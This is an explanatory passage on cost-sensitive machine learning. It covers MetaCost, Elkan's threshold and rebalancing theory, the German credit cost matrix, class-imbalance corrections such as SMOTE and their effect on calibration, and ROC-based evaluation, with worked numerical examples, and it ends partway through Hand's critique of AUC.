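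Turney's 1995 program, ICET, evolved candidate solutions over many generations and included the cost of errors in the score that determined which ones survived. In 2000 he presented a list of cost types at a workshop on cost-sensitive learning at Stanford. According to Ling and Sheng, the list included, besides errors, the cost of acquiring more examples, measuring each attribute, computing the answer and having people work with the system. Turney argued that these other costs can be judged only in relation to the cost of errors. Other researchers assumed that nobody would know the error costs in advance, and used ROC curves to compare classifiers across many possible cost ratios.

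### MetaCost

Making each learning method cost-sensitive separately took a lot of work. In 1999 Pedro Domingos published MetaCost, a procedure that can be wrapped around any classifier and handles any number of classes and any cost matrix. It has four steps:

1. Draw many random samples from the training set, with replacement, and train a model on each one. This technique is called bagging, and it makes the estimates more stable.
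2. Combine the models' predictions to estimate the probability of each class for every training example.
3. Calculate the expected cost of each possible label, and give the example the cheapest one.
4. Train a single new model on the relabelled examples, with no further reference to costs.

Suppose that step 2 gives one of the hospital's past patients a 0.35 probability of a lung infection, 0.20 of a heart attack and 0.45 of indigestion. Step 3 then works as follows:

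| Label | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lung infection | 0.20 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 | 0.85 |
| Heart attack | 0.35 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 | 1.15 |
| Indigestion | 0.35 × 2 + 0.20 × 6 | 1.90 |

MetaCost relabels the patient as having a lung infection, even if the hospital has confirmed indigestion. Weighting each probability by CART's row totals would instead favour a diagnosis of heart attack (0.20 × 8 = 1.6, against 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for a lung infection), because the totals do not distinguish between the hospital's possible mistakes.

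The University of Waikato's *Metacost*, a page about the version in the university's Weka software, explains that keeping all the bagged models and applying the costs to their combined predictions should give similar results. MetaCost's advantage is that it produces a single model, which is faster and may be readable. But the relabelled data no longer show which patients had which condition, so a hospital that revises its cost matrix has to relabel the examples and train again.

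Sheng and Ling (2006), in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, compared MetaCost with three other methods on 12 datasets, using a decision-tree program called C4.5. In one experiment they set the cost of an error on each class to roughly the size of the other class, which made errors on the rarer class more expensive. In another they made one error 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as costly as the other. The table shows on how many datasets each method beat, tied with or lost to MetaCost:

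| Method | Costs set by class sizes | Cost ratios of 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight the training examples | 9 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 3 / 4 |
| Tune the threshold on training data | 9 / 1 / 2 | 6 / 3 / 3 |
| Apply costs to each new case | 7 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 / 10 |

Sheng and Ling suspected that MetaCost overfits, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the training data, because the same learner relabels the examples and then learns from them. The results are less decisive than they look, because a win meant a lower cost at three or more of the four settings tested, however small the difference, and threshold tuning was Sheng and Ling's own proposal. The last row is also odd, because Waikato expects that approach to behave like MetaCost, but it did much worse at the higher cost ratios.

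### What makes a cost matrix reasonable

Elkan published a general theory of the two-class problem in 2001. He began with two "reasonableness" conditions, which require a wrong answer to cost more than the right answer for the same case. If C(i,j) is the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, the conditions are C(1,0) > C(0,0) and C(0,1) > C(1,1).

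In the bowel screening example, sending a healthy person home costs 0 and referring one costs 1. If an official changed the 0 to 3, perhaps to allow for lingering worry, referral would cost less for healthy and sick people alike. The best policy would then be to refer everyone, which requires no model. Elkan left readers to work out what happens when both conditions fail. In that case the rule reverses and the programme should refer the people at lowest risk, which suggests that someone has swapped the rows of the cost matrix.

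If the conditions hold, the threshold is

p* = (C(1,0) − C(0,0)) / (C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1))

Suppose a second programme sets the costs for a healthy person at 3 for sending them home and 5 for referring them, and the costs for a person with cancer at 32 and 12. Its threshold is 2 / (2 + 20), or 1/11, the same as with the original costs of 0, 1, 10 and 0, so the two programmes would make the same decision about every patient even though all four costs differ. Adding the same amount to both costs in a column doesn't affect any decision, and neither does changing the unit, which leaves only one of the four degrees of freedom, the cost ratio.

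### Rebalancing, and why Elkan advised against it

Elkan's rule for altering the proportions of the two classes in the training data works whatever threshold a learning program has built in, not only for the usual 0.5. If the built-in threshold is p0 and the desired one is p*, the number of negative examples should be multiplied by

(p* / (1 − p*)) × ((1 − p0) / p0)

Suppose a bank has records of 200 fraudulent and 9,800 legitimate card payments, and wants to block any payment with a fraud risk above 5%. If its software blocks payments that score above 0.5, the factor for legitimate payments is (0.05 / 0.95) × 1, or 0.053, so the bank should keep all 200 frauds and about 516 legitimate payments for training. If the software blocks above 0.2, the factor is four times as large, 0.21, and the bank should keep about 2,063 legitimate payments. To check the second factor, consider 100 similar payments,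 5 of them fraudulent. Keeping 21% of the 95 legitimate ones leaves 20, so 5 out of 25 are now fraudulent, which matches the software's threshold of 0.2. CART had used the special case in which the built-in threshold is 0.5 and correct decisions cost nothing.

If a bank whose model has a built-in threshold of 0.5 used the formula backwards, multiplying the number of legitimate payments in its training data by 19 instead of dividing it by 19, it would block only payments with a risk above 95%. The bank also needs to choose which legitimate payments to delete at random, regardless of their features. If it deleted mostly small ones, the model would learn that small payments are suspicious.

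Elkan also showed how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. His method multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the odds of the new base rate and divides them by the odds of the old one. If fraud rises from 2% of payments to 4%, a payment that scored 0.03 has a real risk of about 0.06, and the bank should now block it. The bank doesn't need to retrain its model as long as fraudulent payments look the same as before, but that assumption fails if thieves change their methods.

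Elkan then argued that rebalancing the training data usually has little effect on the learning methods of the time. Bayesian classifiers model each class separately, so changing the class proportions alters only the estimated base rate. For decision trees, he considered measures of mixing of the form p^a × (1 − p)^b. When a + b = 1, as with the square root of p(1 − p), a new base rate multiplies every question's score by the same amount, so the tree stays the same. The Gini index does not have this property, but Elkan expected the effect to be small because all these measures have similar shapes. In the R developers' test, swapping the costs left the tree's early questions unchanged, which fits his expectation.

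Pruning, the step that cuts back a tree after it has grown, is much more sensitive to class proportions. When positives are rare, C4.5 often prunes the whole tree to a single group and labels everything negative. Elkan recommended leaving the tree unpruned and smoothing its probabilities. If k of the n training examples in a group are positive, the smoothed estimate is (k + 1) / (n + 2). A group with three frauds out of three gets 0.8 instead of 1, and a group with none out of eight gets 0.1 instead of 0.

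He generally advised training on the data as given and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. But for methods such as naive Bayes, whose probabilities are usually too extreme though they tend to rank cases correctly, he advised finding the threshold by experiment.

### The German credit matrix

Elkan's best-known example of a badly constructed cost matrix comes from Statlog, a project that compared classification methods in the early 1990s. Its German credit dataset describes 1,000 loan customers, 700 good risks and 300 bad ones, and comes with this matrix:

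| | Would default | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Approve the loan | 5 | 0 |

The informal justification was that correct decisions cost nothing, a bad loan loses 5 of principal, and turning away a good customer forgoes a profit of 1. Elkan objected that a bank that denies a loan has the same amount of money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it, so the two entries in the top row, the costs of denial, must be equal.

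He demonstrated the problem with four customers. In one scenario, the bank has one customer of each type. In the other, it lends to four people who all repay:

| Scenario | Change in the bank's assets | Cost under the German matrix |
|---|---|---|
| One customer of each type | 0 + 0 − 5 + 1 = −4 | 0 + 1 + 5 + 0 = 6 |
| Four loans, all repaid | +4 | 0 |
| Difference | 8 | 6 |

Any consistent accounting method should give a difference of 8. The German matrix gives 6 because it uses two baselines. The baseline is a bank that has not lent for people who would default, and a bank that has already earned the profit for people who would repay. Elkan suggested recording benefits instead, measured from the bank's position before the decision. Denying a loan is then worth 0 in both columns, a bad loan −5 and a good loan +1.

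The incoherent matrix still leads to the right decisions. Written as costs, the coherent version has zeros in the top row, and 5 and −1 in the bottom row. Adding 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column produces the German matrix, so both versions lead to denying a loan when the risk of default exceeds 1/6. The error changes only the total costs, adding 1 for every good customer, and the second scenario has two more good customers than the first.

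People read the totals, however, and the matrix is still in use. An example in the scikit-learn documentation applies it to the same data and cites Elkan's paper, but does not mention his objection. The model's errors cost 232 at the default threshold of 0.5 and 134 after tuning. The example tests the model on a quarter of the customers, 250 people, of whom 175 are good risks. Subtracting each cost from 175 converts it to Elkan's accounting, which gives a loss of 57 at the default threshold and a profit of 41 after tuning. The published costs do not show this change from loss to profit, or that a bank using the default would have done better to refuse everyone and break even.

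A comment in the scikit-learn code also cites Elkan's formula for the claim that a well-calibrated model could use a threshold of 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. The tuned threshold was 0.02, far below both figures. It rose to 0.28 when tuned on the same records used to train the model, a practice the documentation warns against.

### The software default of 0.5

Scikit-learn's guide to thresholds describes the default as a "hard-coded" rule. The library's standard prediction command returns the positive class when the estimated probability is above 0.5. For models that produce a different kind of score, the cut-off is 0. The guide calls these rules "most certainly not ideal for most use cases", and a copy from May 2026 has the same wording.

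The library now includes a tool for choosing a threshold. It divides the training data into five parts, trains a model on four, tests thresholds on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. It picks the threshold with the best average result on a measure the user chooses. The default measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives correctly cleared. On the German data, this default makes missing a bad risk 700/300, or about 2.3, times as bad as refusing a good one, although the ratio in the matrix supplied with the data is 5. Someone who uses the tool to avoid one default cost ratio can therefore end up with another, set by the sizes of the classes.

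### Costs that differ from case to case

A single cost matrix assumes that every mistake of the same kind is equally bad. For card payments, this is plainly false, because a bank loses far more by approving a fraudulent payment of $1,000 than one of $10. Elkan suggested the following benefits to the bank for a payment of x dollars:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +$20 | −$20 |
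| Approve | −x | +0.02x |

Refusing a fraudulent payment may prevent more fraud and lead to an arrest, while refusing a legitimate one annoys a customer. The two matrix entries for refusal therefore differ, though Elkan did not allow them to differ for loans. His objection to the German matrix holds only if refusing a good applicant has no similar side effects, such as driving the person to another bank.

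Refusal has the higher expected benefit when the probability of fraud exceeds (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x), so the threshold depends on the amount:

| Payment | Refuse if the risk of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

The scikit-learn documentation includes a version of this problem with 284,807 real card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains €50, and refusing a legitimate one loses €5. On half of the data, approving everything earned €221,445. A model with a threshold of 0.5 earned €244,920, and tuning the threshold to 0.03 raised this to €249,433. But the tuner applies one threshold to every payment. With these gains and losses, 0.03 is right for a payment of about €316, too low for smaller ones and too high for larger ones.

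The bank knows the size of each payment, but often the cost is as uncertain as the class. Bianca Zadrozny and Elkan addressed this problem in a 2001 report. Elkan (2001) summarised their approach in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* It estimates both the probability and the cost for each new case. Suppose a charity pays $1 to send a letter. Writing to someone with a 10% chance of giving $5 brings in 50 cents on average, while writing to someone with a 2% chance of giving $80 brings in $1.60, so the charity should write only to the less likely donor.

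The charity knows the size of a gift only for people who gave. These donors may differ from everyone else on the mailing list, so a model trained only on their gifts can make poor predictions for the others. Economists call this sample selection bias, and Zadrozny and Elkan adapted a remedy from the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of giving, then used that estimate when predicting the amount. Elkan reported that their methods did well in a comparison with MetaCost on a large dataset from a 1998 data-mining contest.

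In 2003 Zadrozny, John Langford and Naoki Abe found a way to build example-specific costs into the training data. Drawing high-cost examples more often, with replacement, produces duplicates, which lead to overfitting, according to Ling and Sheng. The 2003 method avoids duplicates by considering each example once and keeping it with probability C/Z, where C is the cost of misclassifying that example and Z is at least the highest cost in the data.

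With Elkan's card benefits, a mistake on a fraudulent payment of $980 costs the bank $1,000, because it loses the payment and misses the $20 benefit of refusing it. A mistake on a legitimate payment of $250 costs $25. If Z is 1,000, the method always keeps the fraudulent payment and keeps the legitimate one with a probability of 0.025, or one in 40 on average. Wrongly refusing 40 such legitimate payments would also cost $1,000, so each mistake on the reduced data represents the same expected cost. An ordinary learner that minimises the number of mistakes therefore also minimises the expected cost.

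A single sample may discard most of the data, so the method, known as Costing, draws several and combines the resulting models. It does not need accurate probabilities, so it is useful for learners that classify well but estimate risk badly. But if a bank changes the cost it assigns to annoying a customer, it has to draw new samples and retrain all the models. Under Elkan's advice, it would only have to recalculate its thresholds.

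## Class imbalance remedies as undeclared choices of error cost

In the late 1990s, companies and hospitals were starting to use machine learning to find rare things, such as fraudulent phone calls and uncommon diseases. Many ran into a problem that Ling and Sheng later described, in which the classifier labels everything negative. If 1% of cases are positive, such a classifier is 99% accurate but finds none of them. Researchers call the uneven split between classes class imbalance, and Gary Weiss gave an example in the data mining newsletter KDnuggets (2001) of a training set with 9,900 examples of one class and 100 of the other. Researchers held a workshop on class imbalance in Austin, Texas, in July 2000. The announcement, AAAI's *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets* (2000), listed it among the issues that emerged as machine learning moved from an academic discipline to an applied science.

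When positive cases are rare and all errors cost the same, always answering no is often the right choice. Anyone who objects to it must therefore already think that a miss is worse than a false alarm. The name "class imbalance" attributes the problem to the data rather than to this judgement about costs. In his invited workshop paper *Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets 101*, Foster Provost asked how much of the problem came from design choices that are easy to fix. He warned that using a standard classifier without adjusting its threshold may be a critical mistake.

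In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues use a simulation to show how a reasonable model can look useless. They trained logistic regression models on artificial patients, 1% of whom had the event of interest. With a threshold of 0.5, the typical model caught none of the events, because hardly any patient's estimated risk reached 50%. The models could still tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, and lowering the threshold to 1% was enough to make them catch events.

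### Changing the data instead of the threshold

Many practitioners changed the training data instead of the threshold. In the bowel screening example, random undersampling would delete healthy people's records until 100 were left, the same as the number of people with cancer. Random oversampling would duplicate the cancer records until there were 9,900.

Duplicates encourage a model to memorise particular patients. In 2002 Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, in *SMOTE*, proposed creating new, synthetic cases instead. For each rare case, the method finds the nearest other rare cases, usually five, and picks one of them. It then creates a new case at a random point on the line between the two:

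new case = x + u × (neighbour − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

Suppose one cancer patient is 60 years old with a stool reading of 40, and a neighbour is 70 with a reading of 100. If u is 0.3, the synthetic patient lies three-tenths of the way between them, at age 63 with a reading of 58. This works less well for sex or blood group, where a value between two categories means nothing, so users have to round the value or use an adapted version of the method.

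SMOTE became popular. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, counted 156 papers from 2021 with "SMOTE" in their titles, and more than 100 variants of the method. Chawla and colleagues had justified SMOTE partly on the grounds that missing a rare case often costs much more than a false alarm. But people who use SMOTE usually create enough synthetic cases to make the classes equal in size, which doesn't require them to say how much more a missed case costs than a false alarm.

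Class weights can do the same job without changing the data. Scikit-learn has a "balanced" setting that gives each class the weight

n / (k × n_c)

where n is the number of examples, k is the number of classes and n_c is the number of examples in the class. For the screening programme, the weight is 10,000 / (2 × 100) = 50 for a person with cancer and 10,000 / (2 × 9,900) = 0.505 for a healthy person. The first weight is 99 times the second.

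### Why balancing a 1% class means a cost ratio of 99

Suppose the programme copies its cancer cases until each appears 99 times, and then trains a classifier to make as few errors as possible. Each missed cancer now produces 99 errors and each false alarm produces one. The total is

99 × (missed cancers) + (false alarms)

which is exactly the total cost of the same mistakes on the original data if a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless colonoscopy. Balanced weights give the same total up to a constant, and undersampling gives it on average. On the original data, the model that refers 500 people and catches 80 of the 100 cancers scored more than four times worse than calling everyone healthy. On the balanced data the same model makes 20 × 99 + 420 = 2,400 errors, against 9,900, so it scores more than four times better.

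If b is the base rate, balancing the classes sets the cost ratio at (1 − b) / b. The matching threshold is b, so a balanced model with the usual cut-off of 0.5 classifies people as positive if their real risk is above average. This is a special case of Elkan's formula for altering class proportions.

Oversampling multiplies the predicted odds by the same factor. Suppose 200 people have identical records and 20 of them had cancer, so the true risk is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. After oversampling, the group contains 20 × 99 = 1,980 cancer records and 180 healthy ones, and the predicted risk is 1,980 / 2,160, or about 92%, which is odds of 11 to 1. A true risk of 1% becomes a predicted risk of 50%, so a cut-off of 0.5 on the predicted risk corresponds to 0.01 on the true risk.

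Logit adjustment, which Aditya Menon and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, makes this shift with an explicit formula. A neural network gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. After training, the method subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the data from its score. For a person with a 10% risk of cancer, the scores might be ln(0.10) = −2.30 for cancer and ln(0.90) = −0.11 for no cancer. Subtracting the logarithms of the class shares, ln(0.01) and ln(0.99), gives 2.30 and −0.10, which convert to 92% and 8%, as before. A second version builds the adjustment into the training loss.

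Menon and colleagues stated openly that they wanted to minimise balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy. Their method has a multiplier, τ, that controls how much of the adjustment to apply. With two classes, the cost ratio is ((1 − b) / b)^τ. For the screening programme, this ratio is 99 when τ = 1 and about 10 when τ = 0.5. Someone who already has a cost ratio in mind could solve for τ.

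### A ratio that comes from the sample

Nothing in this calculation refers to the harm that an error causes. SVDS's *Learning from Imbalanced Classes*, a tutorial from a data consulting firm, lists typical base rates for several rare events. Balancing would imply these cost ratios:

| Event | Share of cases | False alarms as bad as one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disk drive fails within a year | 1% | 99 |
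| Factory product is defective | 0.1% | 999 |
| Online ad leads to a conversion, such as a purchase | 0.1% to 0.0001% | 999 to 999,999 |

At the lowest of these conversion rates, an advertiser that balanced its data would act as if missing one buyer were as bad as showing the ad to almost a million people who will not buy. For defective products, the ratio would be 999 whether the defect was a faulty brake or a crooked label.

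The ratio also changes with the sample. If the screening programme adds the records of 10,000 people in their twenties, none of whom had cancer, the base rate falls to 0.5% and the ratio rises from 99 to 199. A 60-year-old with a 0.7% risk was below the old threshold of 1% but is above the new one of 0.5%, so this person now gets a colonoscopy because of records that contain no information about 60-year-olds. If cancer became twice as common, the original ratio of 99 would fall to 49, as if each missed cancer had become half as bad.

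People who balance their data often describe it as treating the classes equally. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a suicide model that Sanderson and colleagues trained with weights of 124/125 for people who died by suicide and 1/125 for those who did not, in order "to assign equal importance to both outcome classes". These weights give one person who died the same importance as 124 who did not. Balancing produces that ratio whenever one person in 125 dies, however bad it is to miss a suicide, though many clinicians might agree that missing one is at least 124 times as bad as a false alarm.

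A stated cost ratio leads to a very different amount of resampling. Weiss suggested that if missing a rare case is twice as bad as a false alarm, the user might double the proportion of rare cases relative to common ones. In the screening programme, that would mean 200 cancer records against 9,900 healthy ones. He added that, ideally, even this would be unnecessary.

An outsider may not be able to tell why a designer chose a weight. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) weighted pneumonia 99 to 1 in an experiment with chest X-rays. They noted that a designer might choose such a weight because missing a case is dangerous, because the classes are imbalanced, or for both reasons.

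### What balancing does to reported risks

If the algebra is right, balancing should barely change how a model ranks patients but should inflate its probabilities by a predictable amount. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE in 24 simulated scenarios. The scenarios had 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, between 3 and 24 predictors, and events in 30%, 10% or 1% of patients. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

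They measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the event than to a random patient without it. None of the three methods raised the median AUC above that of the uncorrected models in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, because it discards so much data. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, it left about 25 patients with the event and 25 without, too few for ordinary logistic regression to fit 24 predictors reliably.

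The study also used data on 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian or nearby tumour, which was malignant in a fifth of them. All the models had an AUC of about 0.80. With a cut-off of 0.5, the uncorrected models detected about 30% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the women without cancer. Balancing raised the first figure to around 70% and lowered the second to around 76%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.192, the share of cancers in the training data, had much the same effect without balancing.

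The balanced models would still mislead a doctor. Suppose a doctor would accept nine unnecessary referrals to catch one cancer, which implies a risk threshold of 10%. With the balanced models' standard cut-off of 0.5, the doctor would refer only women whose true risk is above about 19%, and would miss too many cancers. Applying the 10% threshold to the balanced scores would be no better, because the doctor would then refer women whose true risk is as low as about 2.6%. In the test data, using the balanced scores with thresholds of 30% or more did more harm than referring nobody.

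*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and some of their original developers retrained them for the study. The typical change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method.

Both studies reported the calibration intercept, which is the amount that has to be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that the model overstates risk. If balancing multiplies the odds by (1 − b) / b, the intercept should be close to minus the logarithm of that number. The measurements fit well:

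| Data | Base rate | Expected intercept | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated patients | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |
| Simulated patients | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulated patients | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Coronary artery disease | 11% | −2.08 | −2.05 to −2.12 |

The first four rows come from van den Goorbergh and colleagues, and the last from one of Andersen and colleagues' logistic regression models. Without balancing, all the intercepts were close to zero.

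The resulting probabilities can be worse than using no model. In a dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, Andersen and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. Undersampling left its AUC at 0.83 but raised the average squared error of its probabilities from 0.027 to 0.184. Telling everyone that their risk was 4% would have given an error of about 0.038.

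One result from Andersen and colleagues suggests how easily a class weight can go unnoticed. A model of cardiovascular death overstated the odds about 27-fold before any resampling, and oversampling barely changed its intercept, from −3.30 to −3.29. About 3% of the patients died, so balancing the classes should inflate the odds about 32-fold. These results are consistent with the original model already using balanced weights, although they do not mention using any.

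The algebra is less accurate for flexible models. In a study of deaths in intensive care, undersampling moved one model's intercept to −3.16, close to the expected −3.03, but oversampling moved it only to −0.91. A flexible model can fit the duplicated patients individually, which probably limits their influence on its predictions for other patients.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, examined flexible models more systematically. They combined six learning methods with four ways of resampling and with no resampling, and trained the resulting 30 models on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 scenarios. On average, no model trained with a correction was better calibrated than the uncorrected ones. The corrected models nearly always overstated risk. The main exception was a random forest (an average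 of many decision trees) trained on oversampled data, but that combination also overstated risk on real records from 34,098 intensive care patients.

These studies used fairly few predictors, and Andersen and colleagues resampled only to equal class sizes, so milder corrections might do less damage. Their conclusions matter most where someone reads the score as a risk. A bank that can investigate only the 50 most suspicious payments each day needs a good ranking, and inflated probabilities do no harm there. But medicine usually needs accurate probabilities, and Flores and colleagues say that developers deliberately train many medical scores on data that is more balanced than the data the scores will be used on.

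### When rebalancing helps

Rebalancing is better justified when the learner itself struggles with rare cases. Often, though, the difficulty is that there are too few of them. Japkowicz and Holte's *Workshop Report* records that participants in Austin distinguished small samples from imbalance. A sample of 100 cancers among 10,000 people provides little evidence about what cancer looks like, and 100 cancers among 200 people would provide just as little. Copying the 100 cases adds no information. SMOTE adds the assumption that a patient who falls between two cancer patients also has cancer, which may not be true.

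Collecting more positive cases helps. If a hospital can afford to have experts label only 1,000 scans, a random selection from a population with a 1% base rate would contain about 10 cancers. Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, found that when the number of training examples is limited, a balanced mix of classes generally gave decision trees a good AUC, while the natural mix did well on error rate. The hospital would benefit from finding extra cancers to label, as long as it then corrects the model's predicted probabilities for the changed mix.

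Imbalance also makes neural networks harder to optimise. In the workshop paper *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets*, Japkowicz set out to show by experiment that imbalance hinders them. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples. If a batch has 32 examples and 1% of the data are positive, 72% of batches contain no positives. Oversampling puts some in nearly every batch.

Focal loss addresses a more extreme version of this problem. Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues at Facebook introduced it in 2017 for programs that locate objects in photographs. Such a program may check 100,000 regions of an image, of which only a handful contain an object. If q is the probability the model gives to the true answer, focal loss is

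−(1 − q)^γ × ln(q)

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values reduce the loss on examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. Suppose an image has 100,000 background regions and 10 objects, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for each background region but only 0.1 for each object. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes a loss of 1,005 and the objects contribute 23, so training would mostly push the background probabilities slightly closer to 1. With γ = 2, the value that worked best for Lin and colleagues, the background contributes 0.1 and the objects 18.7.

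Focal loss weights examples by difficulty, not by class, so it does not imply a cost ratio of its own. It distorts probabilities because it is not a proper scoring rule. With γ = 2, the prediction that minimises the loss for a case with a true probability of 10% is about 31%. Lin and colleagues also weighted the classes, and their best setting gave objects a weight of 0.25 and background 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, those weights would make a false alarm count three times as much as a missed object, the opposite of what balancing the classes would do. They chose the weights because they improved detection scores.

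Weaker learning methods also gain from rebalancing. Elor and Averbuch-Elor compared five kinds of oversampling on 73 datasets, using seven classifiers. Oversampling improved the AUC of a simple neural network, a support vector machine, a decision tree and AdaBoost, an early method for combining weak classifiers. Among the three classifiers they counted as state of the art, all of which combine many trees, it improved LightGBM but not XGBoost or CatBoost. CatBoost without balancing had the best average AUC of all, so switching to a better learner helped more than resampling the data.

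They also found a likely reason for SMOTE's reputation. When they kept the threshold at 0.5 and measured F1, a score that combines the share of positives caught with the share of alarms that are correct, oversampling helped every classifier, but SMOTE and its variants did no better than plain duplication. When they tuned the threshold, oversampling helped only the simple neural network and the support vector machine, which produced only a yes or no and so had no threshold to tune. SMOTE also looked much better when they chose its settings using the test data, a practice they found in earlier studies.

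Carriero and colleagues found similar differences between methods. When only 2% of patients had the event, every correction improved how well support vector machines and random forests ranked patients, but worsened XGBoost's ranking. Andersen and colleagues found one clear gain, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but also raised its average squared error from 0.016 to 0.118.

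A team that needs rebalancing to train its model can often correct the distorted probabilities afterwards. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues proposed a formula for this in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In simulations and on data from a large stroke trial, the corrected models were generally much better calibrated and ranked patients just as well. For the screening programme, the correction divides the odds by 99, which turns 92% back into 10%. The correction is less reliable for SMOTE and for flexible models, where the distortion may not be a constant factor. Carriero and colleagues found that shifting the log-odds did not always restore calibration. The team should check the corrected probabilities on data with the original base rate before it uses a cost ratio to set the threshold.

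## What accuracy, AUC and F1 assume when the costs are unknown

Teams that balance their training data choose a cost ratio without stating it. Other teams say they cannot state one and compare their models using a measure that does not seem to need it, but every measure that ranks classifiers weighs misses against false alarms somehow. These teams have some excuse for not stating a ratio. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says that error costs are very hard to determine even in financial services, where they might look straightforward.

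Accuracy, like the 0-1 loss, sets the cost ratio to 1. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) warns that costs set implicitly in this way may be wrong.

### Keeping every cost ratio in view

Suppose the bowel screening programme has two new models, A and B, which sort its 10,000 participants into high, medium and low risk. The programme can refer only the high-risk group or the medium-risk group as well. As before, 100 participants have cancer, and the costs are in units of one needless colonoscopy:

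| Policy | Cancers found | Healthy people referred | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high only | 50 | 99 | **599** | 5,049 |
| A, high and medium | 70 | 1,980 | 2,280 | 4,950 |
| B, high only | 20 | 99 | 899 | 8,019 |
| B, high and medium | 90 | 1,980 | 2,080 | **2,970** |

A is the better model at a ratio of 10 and B at a ratio of 99.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a technique from post-war radar research, plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged, with one point for each threshold. A's curve starts at (0, 0), where the programme refers nobody, passes through (0.01, 0.50) and (0.20, 0.70), and ends at (1, 1), where it refers everyone. B's curve passes through (0.01, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.90), so the curves cross.

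The chart contains no costs, but a cost ratio r and a base rate b together define a slope on it. Two points have the same expected cost if the line between them has the slope

(1 − b) / (b × r)

At a ratio of 10, the slope for the programme is 9.9, so referring another 1% of the healthy people is worthwhile only if it catches at least another 9.9% of the cancers. At a ratio of 99, the slope is 1.

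Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, used these slopes to find the classifiers worth keeping. Imagine stretching a string over the top of all the points on the chart, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The string follows what they call the ROC convex hull, and a classifier that does not touch it cannot be the best choice at any cost ratio or base rate. In the example, the string touches only two of the four policies, as well as the two that need no model:

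| Cost ratio | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Refer nobody |
| 2 to 47 | A, high only |
| 47 to 792 | B, high and medium |
| Above 792 | Refer everyone |

An official who can say only that the ratio is between 5 and 40 therefore knows enough to choose A. Provost and Fawcett suggested keeping all the classifiers on the hull and choosing among them during use, because costs and base rates change.

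Such a hybrid can sometimes beat every classifier it combines. If the programme assigned each participant at random to A's high-only policy or B's wider one, it would find about 70 cancers with 1,110 referrals, whereas A alone would need 2,050. But two people with identical test results could then receive different treatment, which a health service would struggle to defend.

Chris Drummond and Robert Holte's cost curves present the same information with cost on the vertical axis. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, explain how they work. The horizontal axis combines the cost ratio and the base rate in one number:

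z = r × b / (r × b + 1 − b)

Each policy is drawn as a straight line from its false positive rate at z = 0 to its miss rate at z = 1. The line for A's high-only policy rises from 0.01 to 0.50, and the line for B's wider policy falls from 0.20 to 0.10. They cross at z = 0.32, which corresponds to the ratio of 47. A model's cost curve follows its lowest line at each value of z, so comparing two curves shows which model has the lower cost and by how much. The curve assumes that the user always finds the best threshold, so it can understate the cost.

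### Hand's objection to the AUC

Many researchers prefer a single number to a chart, and often choose the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The AUC is 0.80 for A and 0.87 for B. A programme with a cost ratio of 10 that picked the model with the higher AUC would choose B, whose errors would cost 50% more than A's.

Researchers already knew that the AUC can mislead when curves cross. Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, argued that it has a more basic fault:

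1. For any cost ratio, a sensible user picks the threshold with the lowest expected cost.
2. A user who does not know the ratio can average these lowest costs over the ratios that seem plausible, giving more weight to the more likely ones.
3. If the weights come from the distribution of the classifier's own scores, and the two error costs add up to 1, the average is 2b(1 − b)(1 − AUC).

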